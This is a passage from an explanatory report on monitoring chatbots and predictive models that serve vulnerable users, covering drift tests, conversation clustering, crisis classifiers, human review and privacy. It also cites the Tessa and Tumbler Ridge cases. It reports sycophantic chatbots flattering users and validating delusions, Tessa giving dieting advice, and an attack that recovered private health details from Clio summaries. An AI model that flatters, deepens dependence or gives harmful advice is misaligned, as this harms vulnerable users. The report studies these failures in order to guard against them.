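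The argument for stating error rates in advance is convincing, but the proposed test assumes that the model is still accurate enough unless there is strong evidence against it. With a tolerance of two percentage points and 50 labelled cases in each period, a rise in errors from 10% to 20% would pass the test about seven times in ten. The smaller the group, the easier it is to pass. For vulnerable users, it would be safer to presume that accuracy has fallen by more than τ until there is evidence that it has not. This requires much more labelling. If the error rate is really still 10%, a team would need about 445 labelled cases in each period for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of five points. A team that cannot collect that many should say that it does not know whether the system is still accurate for that group.

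The tests also assume that the cases within each period are independent. Messages from the same woman usually resemble each other, so 500 messages from 50 women contain much less information than 500 messages from 500 women, and a test that doesn't account for this will raise too many false alarms. The team can reduce the problem by using only one message per woman in each period. Turning whole messages into long lists of numbers creates another problem, because a test may need more cases to detect a change as the lists get longer.

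Chatbots, which the framework does not cover, are even harder to test than predictive models, whose predictions can be judged right or wrong once the outcome is known. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and an accurate reply can still fail to tell a woman that she needs to go to hospital.

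## Detecting changes in chatbot use and behaviour

People can start using a chatbot for something its designers never planned, even while it still answers the original kinds of question correctly. Suppose an aid organisation runs a chatbot to help refugees apply for asylum, find housing and register with a doctor. After a few months, some users begin to write about nightmares, grief and relatives they cannot reach. Message length and the mix of languages hardly change, so a detector that tracks only those features raises no alarm. The organisation has to track what people write about to detect this usage drift.

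### Measuring usage drift from free text

The team first removes names, phone numbers and asylum case numbers from the messages. This is not enough, because a phrase such as "the only dentist in our camp" identifies someone without a name. Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping chats, therefore uses a model to summarise each conversation without private details. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) treats a detail as private even if it identifies only a small group, such as a village of 100 people.

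Software then turns each summary into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar lists. A method called k-means sorts the lists into k groups. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. The aim is to make

Σ ‖vᵢ − cᵢ‖²

as small as possible, where vᵢ is the embedding of summary i and cᵢ is the centre of its group. The team has to choose k. If k is 5, grief may disappear into a large group about daily life. If k is 500, it may end up in dozens of groups too small to compare.

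A model reads examples from each group and writes a label for it. The team should sort the messages from both periods together, since two separate sortings would produce groups that don't match. In the refugee service, the comparison might look like this:

| Topic | January (10,000 conversations) | July (12,000 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum papers | 46% | 41% |
| Housing and money | 31% | 29% |
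| Health care | 21% | 21% |
| Grief, fear and loneliness | 2% | 9% |

Conversations about grief, fear and loneliness have risen from 200 to 1,080. A breakdown by language shows that they make up 21% of July's conversations in Dari and 5% of those in other languages. Dari accounts for a quarter of all July conversations. Most of the Dari conversations on these subjects come from a single region. Staff read a random sample of them and learn that the region's only Dari-speaking counsellor left in May.

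The team also needs to count people, because the 1,080 conversations could come from 1,000 people who mostly wrote once or from 60 people who each wrote 18 times. The second group would worry a counsellor more.

A rise in the share of users who describe a chatbot as a companion can mean that existing users have changed or that different people have arrived. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, separated the two by surveying the same people twice, about a year apart. They asked users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, to describe their relationship with chatbots in their own words. An LLM extracted the types of relationship, and software grouped them by meaning. Among the 331 people who answered both times and still used chatbots, the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 (52%) to 217 (66%). The narrower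 category "supportive companion" rose only from 40.2% to 42.3%, so the size of the drift depended on how narrowly the researchers defined the categories. The figures also leave out 108 people who had stopped using Character.AI, some of whom may have drifted the other way.

Sorting errors distort small groups most. Suppose the software puts 94% of conversations into the right one of ten groups and spreads the rest evenly across the other nine. If 2% of conversations are really about grief, the software will put about 2.5% in the grief group, and about a quarter of those will not belong there. Staff should therefore read a random sample from the group before anyone acts on its size. They should also read some conversations from the other groups, because one in which a man writes "I can't sleep since the letter came" may be filed under asylum papers.

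### Usage analysis by AI developers

The companies that build the models analyse use on a much larger scale. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats in several languages and found that it assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a small organisation could afford a similar tool. In real conversations, they found that those in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to discuss care of the elderly. They also found a network of accounts generating search keywords on the same topic, though each conversation complied with the rules.

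OpenAI used 25 automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than three million conversations, without anyone reading them (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the cues. In a preliminary sample, most classifiers detected cues three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. Comparisons between long and short conversations are less reliable, because one emotional message was enough to mark a whole conversation.

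The aid organisation could not rely on either company to notice its problem. Phang and colleagues analysed only English. Clio does not analyse use by location, so it could not have found the region that lost its counsellor. The published Clio results also exclude business customers, including organisations whose software uses the model through Anthropic's programming interface, as a charity's chatbot typically would. Anthropic runs some safety checks on that traffic but did not publish the results.

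To protect privacy, Clio also discards any group with too few accounts or conversations in general analysis, so if a dozen Tigrinya speakers wrote about suicide, the results might not show it. Anthropic drops this rule for safety investigations, where a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues still warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, even when the consequences are serious. They also warn that, like any chat log, it does not show what people do afterwards.

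Lowering the minimum group size would reveal more rare problems but expose more people. In Anthropic's own audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final groups. But *CLIOPATRA* (2026) tested the method against a deliberate attack and found that the summaries still contained ages, symptoms and diseases, even though the model had instructions to leave out personal information. In one setting, the attack extracted private information from 39% of the targeted chats. In another, simple text matching recovered the disease of up to 71% of targeted users, about twice the rate for an attacker who could not see Clio's output. An aid organisation should therefore treat even its summaries as sensitive, particularly if a hostile government might want to identify its users.

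### Harm that builds over many conversations

Grouping conversations shows how a whole population's use is changing, but not whether one person is getting worse. Suppose a user of the refugee service first asks about family reunification. A month later he is writing about his missing brother every night, and he has stopped going to his language class because he is too tired. Each of the chatbot's replies is kind and accurate, and several suggest that he see a counsellor, so a reviewer who read any one of them would approve it.

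Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* compares these harms to a slow computer intrusion in which each step is too small to trigger an alarm. It cites an analysis of more than 391,000 messages from users who had poor outcomes. Over 70% of the messages contained sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. The analysis has no matching figure for users who came to no harm, so it cannot show that sycophancy caused the outcomes.

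*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, *JMIR Mental Health*, 2026) argues that safety evaluation should follow whole trajectories. Clinicians are seeing a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Most safety tests score a single reply or a conversation of a few turns, but a harmful spiral can run to hundreds of exchanges. The article therefore recommends recording when a warning sign first appears, how the user's certainty changes and whether the chatbot challenges or confirms false beliefs. One of its cases is a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. Such cases show that a long series of conversations can precede a death, but not how often this happens or what would have happened without the chatbot.

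Morrin and colleagues also list harms that can develop even if no reply is overtly unsafe: compulsive use, lost sleep, withdrawal from other people and a narrowing of attention around the chatbot. They describe these as clinical signs and do not specify how to measure them from logs. An operator could try the following:

| Sign | Possible measure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive use | Conversations per week and the time between them | An asylum deadline is approaching |
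| Lost sleep | Share of messages sent between midnight and 5 a.m. local time | The user works nights or shares a phone |
| Narrowing attention | Variety of topics per month | One urgent problem has pushed out the rest |
| Withdrawal from people | Mentions of cancelled plans, or answers to a direct question about contact with others | The user has moved and is settling in |

The variety of topics can be expressed as a single number. If pⱼ is the share of a user's messages on topic j, then

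N = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

is the effective number of topics. A user who divides his messages equally between four topics has N = 4. If 85% of them are later about his brother and 5% are about each of the other three topics, N falls to 1.8.

Comparing each person with their own past makes more sense than comparing them with the average user, since a night-shift nurse may always have written at 3 a.m. But the operator then has to link a person's conversations over time, which removing identifiers is partly meant to prevent. OpenAI compromised by attaching the classifiers' labels to internal user numbers without storing the text for the study. An aid organisation could likewise keep only counts and topic labels, though a record that someone writes about grief every night is still sensitive.

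Operators cannot determine from chat logs alone how a person is doing. Morrin and colleagues point out that two people can write similar words in very different mental states, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. They want clinicians to report suspected cases and consenting patients to donate transcripts that researchers can link to health records. Until someone does that work, operators have no tested threshold for any of the four measures.

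### Testing the warning signs against long-term studies

The best-known long-term study is a four-week experiment by MIT and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels.

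That finding is only a correlation, because the participants decided how long to chat. Someone whose friend moves away in the second week might become lonelier and therefore chat more. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this, and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) raises a similar objection. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day and the highest was 28, so the study provides little evidence about people who write for hours every night.

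The researchers assigned conversation types at random, which makes this comparison better evidence about causes. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Emotional content alone is therefore an unreliable warning sign. However, the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting, which depended on the assigned group, and this can reintroduce the bias that random assignment removes.

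In Zhang and colleagues' year-long study of heavier social use, people who stayed more involved with chatbots reported lower well-being, and spending less time with others in person statistically accounted for most of this link. However, the study measured time with others, well-being and current chatbot use in the same follow-up survey, so the results would look much the same if people who felt low saw their friends less and turned to a chatbot instead. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the follow-up survey, and the indirect associations were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

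*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger causal evidence. The researchers randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the 14-day group also met more people in person. Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The study found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being.

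The effect on loneliness is small and still uncertain. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own feelings, so some may have felt better because they expected to. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the other group. The researchers had designed the study to detect an effect three times as large. Everyone who took part had also been willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

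In the study, how long participants had had a ChatGPT account predicted how much the break reduced their loneliness, but the daily time they reported spending with AI did not. 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversation topics collected. An operator who watched for heavy use or emotional topics could therefore have missed most of these people. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small requests for help, and some participants described asking relatives for recipes during the break. A refugee who asks a chatbot how to register with a doctor may likewise lose a reason to talk to a neighbour.

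A chatbot's style can also change users' preferences without a matching change in their well-being. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) randomly varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with the user over 20 daily sessions, and found that users' preferences depended on how strongly it did so. According to Zhao and colleagues, the same experiment found limited evidence of changes in psychological well-being.

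Withdrawal from other people has the most support in these studies of the four warning signs, but it is the hardest to see in a log. Occasionally asking users when they last spent time with someone would probably be more informative than counting their minutes of chatbot use. The evidence for monitoring night-time use and a narrowing range of topics is still mainly clinical observation.

### Comparing two versions of a chatbot

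To detect a version change, the team sends the same reference set to the old and new versions and compares the outcomes. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define the share of cases whose outcome changes as

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

where g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the outcomes that the old and new versions choose for message x, such as answering it, declining to answer or passing it to a person.

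Suppose the refugee service has 500 test messages from people in crisis, all of which should be escalated to a member of staff.

| | New version escalates | New version gives an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Old version escalates | 468 | 12 |
| Old version gives an ordinary answer | 3 | 17 |

The outcome changes in 15 cases, so D = 15/500 = 3%. In 12 of them, a person in crisis who would have reached a member of staff now gets an ordinary answer. In the other three, the new version corrects an old mistake. The direction of the changes matters more than the total, because D would still be 3% if all 15 were corrections, even though the new version would then be safer than the old one.

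The team should also check who is affected. If all 12 new failures are among the 40 messages in Dari, the new version has introduced failures on 30% of the messages in that language. Comparing only the overall escalation rates, 96% for the old version and 94.2% for the new one, would make the change look minor. If the new version had corrected as many failures as it introduced, the overall rates would have been identical and the team would have seen no change.

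Some differences will be due to chance, because an LLM's answers vary. Suppose the old version always escalates 465 of the messages, never escalates five and escalates the other 30 half the time. Two runs of this version would differ on 15 messages on average, as many as in the table. But chance differences should go in both directions about equally often, and a split as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur only about 3.5% of the time. The team can measure the effect of chance directly by running every message several times on each version.

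Abbas and colleagues note that D does not detect changes in content that leave the type of outcome the same. A change in tone, such as the 2025 GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT too flattering, could leave D at zero. The team therefore has to score the replies as well as the outcomes.

Tests that use single messages also cannot measure how a version behaves late in a conversation. Morrin and colleagues describe an OpenAI test that used 40-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversations went on, while the October version was steadier. A reference set should therefore include long conversations, but replaying a stored one tests only the next reply. The earlier replies came from the old version, and the user might have responded differently to the new one. Simulated users can continue the conversation, though they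 may not behave like real people in crisis.

Suppliers do not always announce their updates, so the team should replay the set on a schedule as well as before its own releases.

### The failure of Tessa

In 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) withdrew a chatbot called Tessa that had given dieting advice. NPR and *The Wall Street Journal* reported on the case that summer. Researchers had designed Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, and it could originally send only prewritten replies. Cass, the company that operated it, added generative AI in a 2022 upgrade. NEDA said it had not authorised the change, while Cass said its contract covered it.

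Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had previously had an eating disorder, tried Tessa in May 2023 and posted about it on Instagram. Tessa had recommended a daily calorie deficit and a weekly weight-loss target, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, also tested Tessa and received similar advice. NEDA took Tessa offline the day after Maxwell's post.

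Outsiders therefore discovered the failure by testing the chatbot months after the upgrade. Ratings might never have exposed it, since a person with an eating disorder may be pleased to receive dieting tips. Replaying a question such as "How can I lose weight?" after the upgrade could have revealed the problem at once, but only if someone had read the replies or checked them for dieting advice. Both versions answered the question, so a team that recorded only whether the chatbot answered, declined or escalated would have found no change. NEDA also needed to know there was a new version to test. An operator's contract can require the supplier to announce updates and keep the old version available until the tests are complete.

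### Monitoring shared capabilities

An organisation that uses one model for many tasks may struggle to test each of them properly. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose that hospitals monitor the capabilities that several applications share, such as summarising, translating or refusing unsafe requests. A traditional prediction model learns one task from one population, so its accuracy is likely to fall as the population changes. Kellogg and colleagues argue that because an LLM is not limited to one task or population, its performance will not inevitably decline, although it may still behave differently with different groups.

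Their main example is a hypothetical hospital that uses an LLM to summarise hospital stays, write notes from recorded visits and prepare discharge instructions for patients. Each application occasionally leaves out information, too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When staff pool the errors from all three, they find that omissions occur if the input exceeds a certain length. The hospital then shortens long inputs before they reach the model, which fixes all three applications.

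Pooling cases makes a weakness shared by several applications easier to detect, but a problem in only one of them harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 2% to 4%, a team needs about 1,140 checked cases in each period. If the hospital checks 400 cases a month from each of its three applications, it would miss the rise in any one of them about six times in ten. If errors rise in all three, the hospital would usually detect the change by pooling the 1,200 cases. But if only one application has become worse, the pooled error rate rises from 2% to just 2.7%, and the hospital would need about 8,000 cases in each period.

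Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk applications will probably still need their own monitoring. The refugee service's crisis messages clearly belong in that category, because an average over all its "classification" tasks would mix them with requests for housing forms. The proposal is more useful for problems that many small services share. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that institutions using the same models could pool what they learn without exchanging patient data, provided they keep their records in a standard format. A refugee charity, a maternity service and a farming service might each have too few Dari messages to measure how well a model understands the language, but together they might have enough.

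The proposal has not yet been tested in practice. It relies on other LLMs to screen most outputs, and people review only the cases those LLMs flag. Kellogg and colleagues say these LLM judges also need validation and continuing oversight. If a judge also has trouble with Dari, it could overlook the same errors in every service that uses it.

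## Serious cases: human review, privacy and legal duties

Pooled records can help a service improve over months, but some messages need a response within minutes. Suppose the man who writes to the refugee service every night about his missing brother types at 2 a.m., "After Friday nobody will have to worry about me." A classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, flags his conversation as a possible suicide risk. Whether he gets help in time depends on how many other conversations the classifier has flagged, who is awake to read them and what that person is allowed to do.

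### From a flag to an action

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles conversations about violence. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, search for signs of danger. Trained staff then review each flagged conversation in context, along with relevant patterns in the user's past behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation, in which investigators assess the risk against structured criteria. If they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police. Banned users can appeal.

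OpenAI handles cases involving suicidal users differently. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI's 2025 policy was for ChatGPT to reply with empathy and give the number of a helpline, such as 988 in the United States. To respect users' privacy, the company did not automatically refer these cases to the police. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, and both the system and a human reviewer detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent without showing them the conversation. In April 2026 the company said adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for similar alerts.

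Treating the two groups differently makes sense because a person threatened by someone else cannot ask the chatbot for help, while a suicidal user can still accept it. A visit from the police may also frighten a suicidal user or put him in more danger. But a reply with a telephone number relies on the user to call, and he may be in no state to do so.

A small service has much the same options, and each needs preparation:

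- A reply with resources is instant and cheap. Someone has to check that the helpline is open at 2 a.m., speaks Dari and is free to call from a phone with no credit.
- A direct handover to a helpline spares the user from having to explain everything again. The service needs an agreement with the helpline beforehand, and the user should normally consent to the transfer.
- An alert to a guardian or relative brings in someone who may be able to reach the user quickly. It can also inform the person he is afraid of.
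- A call to emergency services may be the only way to save a life, but the chat log may not show where the user is.
- Suspending the chatbot's free-form replies makes sense if they are making things worse. A fixed message and a way to reach a person should stay in place, because otherwise the service cuts off someone in the middle of a crisis.

The process can fail before it reaches any of these actions if investigators are not looking for the problem, however many investigators there are. In the period described in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.

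A monitoring system can also produce a signal that no one acts on. Fortune (2025) covers an analysis by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, of how a user named Brooks developed delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had classifiers that could detect that the chatbot was validating him too much, but the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Brooks also wrote repeatedly to the company's support staff, describing the psychological harm and quoting the conversations. According to Adler, the staff gave him advice on personalisation settings and did not pass his case to the safety team. Support staff therefore need the same route to a crisis reviewer as the classifier has.

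### Base rates and the cost of a false alarm

Real crises are rare, so even an accurate classifier will mostly flag people who are not in one. Suppose a service has a million conversations, 1,000 of which involve a real crisis. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the crises, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 99% of the other conversations. It flags

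0.90 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 999,000 = 900 + 9,990 = 10,890 conversations.

Only 900 of these flags are real crises, so the classifier's precision is about 8%. Precision is low because the small error rate applies to a group 999 times as large as the group in crisis. If a reviewer can read 100 conversations a day, at just under five minutes each, reviewing all the flags takes 109 reviewer-days.

The team can reduce its workload by making the classifier stricter, but the classifier will then miss more people. The sensitivities of the two stricter settings below are invented.

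| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags | Share that are real | Reviewer-days | Crises missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 99% | 10,890 | 8% | 109 | 100 |
| Medium | 70% | 99.9% | 1,699 | 41% | 17 | 300 |
| Strict | 50% | 99.99% | 600 | 83% | 6 | 500 |

The strict setting has the best precision but misses half the people in crisis. Moving from strict to medium finds 200 more crises for about 1,100 more flags, or between five and six reviews for each crisis. Moving from medium to loose finds another 200 but takes 46 reviews for each, about half a day's work for a reviewer. That seems well worth doing for a possible suicide, as long as the service has enough reviewers.

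If it doesn't, the flags form a queue. The loose setting produces an average of 363 flags a day over 30 days. Three reviewers can read 300 a day, so the backlog grows by 63 a day and reaches 1,890 by the end of the month. If the team read the flags in order, someone flagged then would wait more than six days, and the man who wrote about Friday would get his answer too late. With a fourth reviewer, the backlog would stop growing on average, but it could still grow on busy days. Round-the-clock cover is a separate problem. A week has 168 hours, so keeping just one reviewer on duty at all times takes at least five people working 40 hours each.

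Sorting the queue helps. Roughly 57 flags a day would also pass the medium setting. The team could keep the loose setting but read those flags first, within minutes, and the rest the same day. However, people who hint at suicide tend to score lower than people who state it, so they would often wait longer even though they may be in just as much danger.

How loose the setting should be also depends on what a flag triggers. An unnecessary helpline number does most users very little harm, but an unnecessary police visit can lead to someone losing a job, a tenancy or an asylum claim, and in some places it can be violent. Human review reduces these mistakes but does not remove them. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the real crises among the 10,890 flags and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms. They would pass on 810 real cases and about 500 mistaken ones, so nearly four in ten of the people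 referred would not be in crisis.

A classifier with an overall sensitivity of 90% can have a much lower sensitivity for messages in Dari. The team is unlikely to discover this from the flagged conversations, because they don't include the missed cases. With the loose setting, about one in 9,900 unflagged conversations contains a missed crisis, so finding ten by reading at random would take nearly 1,000 reviewer-days. It is more practical to read conversations that scored just below the threshold in each language, test the classifier on crisis messages written by native speakers, and trace back any case that staff or a helpline learned about in another way.

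### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gives the company's estimates of how many users show signs of three kinds of distress. The last column shows the equivalent number of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
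|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users fall into more than one row, so the rows cannot be added together. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

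OpenAI built detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to define each kind of conversation, and had outside clinicians review its definitions. It then estimated how often such conversations occur in live use. The company calls the results an initial analysis and warns that small differences in measurement can change them a lot. The invented classifier shows why. It flags 1.089% of conversations, when only 0.1% are real crises. If the team knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct for them:

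true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With a false-positive rate of 1%, this gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.1%. But if the false-positive rate is really 0.95%, the estimated true share from the same flags is 0.16%, so an error of 0.05 percentage points in the classifier's specificity raises the estimate by more than half.

Outsiders cannot check how OpenAI handled this. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a Pulitzer Center investigation first published in *The Observer*, reports that the company has not disclosed how it defines or detects AI-associated delusions. Members of OpenAI's well-being advisory council did not know how the company had reached the psychosis figure, and one said more information would be welcome. OpenAI has since repeated that its estimates are uncertain and may change significantly, but its April 2026 account of its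 safety work contains no newer estimates.

OpenAI counted people whose messages showed possible signs of distress. Its estimates show that a very large number of people bring possible emergencies to a chatbot, but they don't measure how many of those emergencies the chatbot caused. Many of these people would have been unwell without ChatGPT, and some may have been writing fiction or asking on behalf of a friend. The count also misses people who never mention how they feel. The figures are often taken to mean more than this. The investigation's introduction, for example, says that chatbot dependence is "reportedly affecting hundreds of thousands of people every week" and leading to breakdown and death.

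That number is too large for humans to review every case. If OpenAI applied the hypothetical classifier once a week to each of its 800 million users, 1.2 million of whom were in crisis, it would get about nine million flags a week, enough work for some 18,000 full-time reviewers. The chatbot's reply is therefore likely to be the only response most suicidal users get, so its quality matters more than the review process.

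OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its own standards by 65% in live conversations about suicide and self-harm. In more than 1,000 test conversations, an automated grader rated the new version as meeting those standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the August 2025 version. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new version than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time. If about half the replies were acceptable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so a good part of the automated score depends on whose judgement the grader was trained to copy.

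### The Tumbler Ridge account

According to the police, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, and then killed herself. She had already killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. About eight months earlier, OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account, read her conversations and decided not to tell the police.

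OpenAI has confirmed the main events. AP's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports the company's first statement, which said that its abuse detection had identified the account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". The company considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), decided that it did not meet the threshold and banned it. OpenAI has also said that Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which it discovered only after the shooting. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the police confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the attack. In April 2026 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police earlier.

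Much of what is known about the internal debate comes from *The Wall Street Journal*. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* relays the Journal's report that Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence over several days, that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police, and that management decided against it. Fortune (2026), summarising the same reporting, attributes the decision to the staff themselves. The difference matters because who made the decision is now at issue in court.

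The victims' lawyers give the most serious account, which no court has yet tested. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) covers 30 complaints filed on 2 September by people who were at the school, after seven families had sued in April. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP. They also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that Altman approved the decision. One complaint makes the claim about Altman "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

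Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators report to him and that public relations played no role. The statements Bond quotes do not address whether the investigators recommended a referral. Internal documents may settle that point if the cases go to trial.

On the undisputed facts, the classifier and the human review both worked, in that staff read the conversations and recognised them as alarming. The outcome depended on the threshold for calling the police, so a more sensitive classifier or a larger review team would not have changed it. Geist (2026) notes in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that the standard at the time was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Someone who describes shootings without naming a place or a date can be dangerous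 without meeting the "imminent" requirement.

OpenAI told Canada's AI minister in a letter that it had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. It said it would refer the June 2025 account to the police under the new criteria. The company did not answer repeated questions from Global News about when it had changed the criteria. OpenAI conceded in the letter that the old threshold was too high for this case, but nobody can say whether a police visit in June 2025 would have prevented the February 2026 shooting.

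Banning the account also gave Van Rootselaar a reason to open another one, where OpenAI no longer knew who she was. A company that bans a dangerous user without telling anyone may lose track of a danger that nobody else knows about. OpenAI now says it takes steps to detect new accounts opened by people it has banned.

Companies should not necessarily report every violent conversation. Suppose 2,000 users a year describe violence in alarming detail and two of them go on to attack someone. Reporting all 2,000 would send the police to 1,998 people who would have hurt nobody, including novelists, people with intrusive thoughts and teenagers showing off. Reporting only the 20 most alarming users would spare nearly all of these people, but it would help only if reviewers can recognise the two attackers, and no published evidence on ChatGPT shows that they can. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent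 users, it failed to report them*, a brief summary of a later *Wall Street Journal* report, puts OpenAI's usual number of police referrals at 15 to 30 a year. Some staff reportedly wanted more referrals, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues for greater transparency instead of more reporting to the police. A company could, for example, publish its threshold, the number of cases it reviews and refers, and how long reviews take. OpenAI's account of its process omits the number of reviewers and the waiting time, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has a backlog. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, goes further and wants independent authority over the companies. He told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are those who make money from them.

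### What watching costs the people watched

The argument for monitoring is that a person may tell a chatbot about a suicide plan he has told nobody else, and if nobody reads it, the chance to help him is lost. Monitoring also harms a much larger group, and for vulnerable users the harm can be severe.

Consent is the first difficulty. A refugee who needs a chatbot to find a doctor will accept almost any terms if there is no other service in her language, so tapping "I agree" doesn't mean she is content for strangers to read about her nightmares. The operator can give her more of a choice by offering the same help in another way, such as by phone or at an office, and by letting her refuse any use of her data that isn't needed for her safety.

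Many people also do not know that anyone might read their messages. *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* (Al-Sibai) describes the anger after OpenAI disclosed, in the middle of a long blog post in August 2025, that it routes conversations about harming others to a small team of reviewers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to show that people also read ChatGPT conversations to improve the model.

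International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports that hundreds of contractors read excerpts from real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted and rate alternative replies from one to seven. They do not see usernames, but they do see a summary of the user's past interactions, which can include a location. A filter first removes names, addresses and phone numbers, though OpenAI concedes that the filter can miss unusual identifying details, especially in short conversations. In some of the conversations, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said confidential. The setting that makes conversations eligible for review is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro users. After the story appeared, OpenAI pointed to a page on its website which states that people may review content to "improve model performance".

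Project Lily may well make ChatGPT safer, since one of its aims is to make the model less sycophantic. But a person who would let a stranger read her message to save her life may not accept its use to improve a product. Crisis messages are particularly tempting to reuse because they are rare and useful for testing. A service should wait until the crisis is over and then ask for separate permission to reuse them. If the person refuses or does not reply, it should delete her messages once the safety work is finished.

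Some people will stop writing if they know that someone is watching. A rough calculation shows when this would cancel out the benefit. Suppose that 1,000 people in crisis write to a chatbot and that its replies alone lead 10% of them to get help, which makes 100 people. With human review, 25% of the 900 detected cases and 10% of the others get help, which makes 235. If a share d of them is put off writing and finds no help elsewhere, review still does more good than harm as long as

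(1 − d) × 235 > 100,

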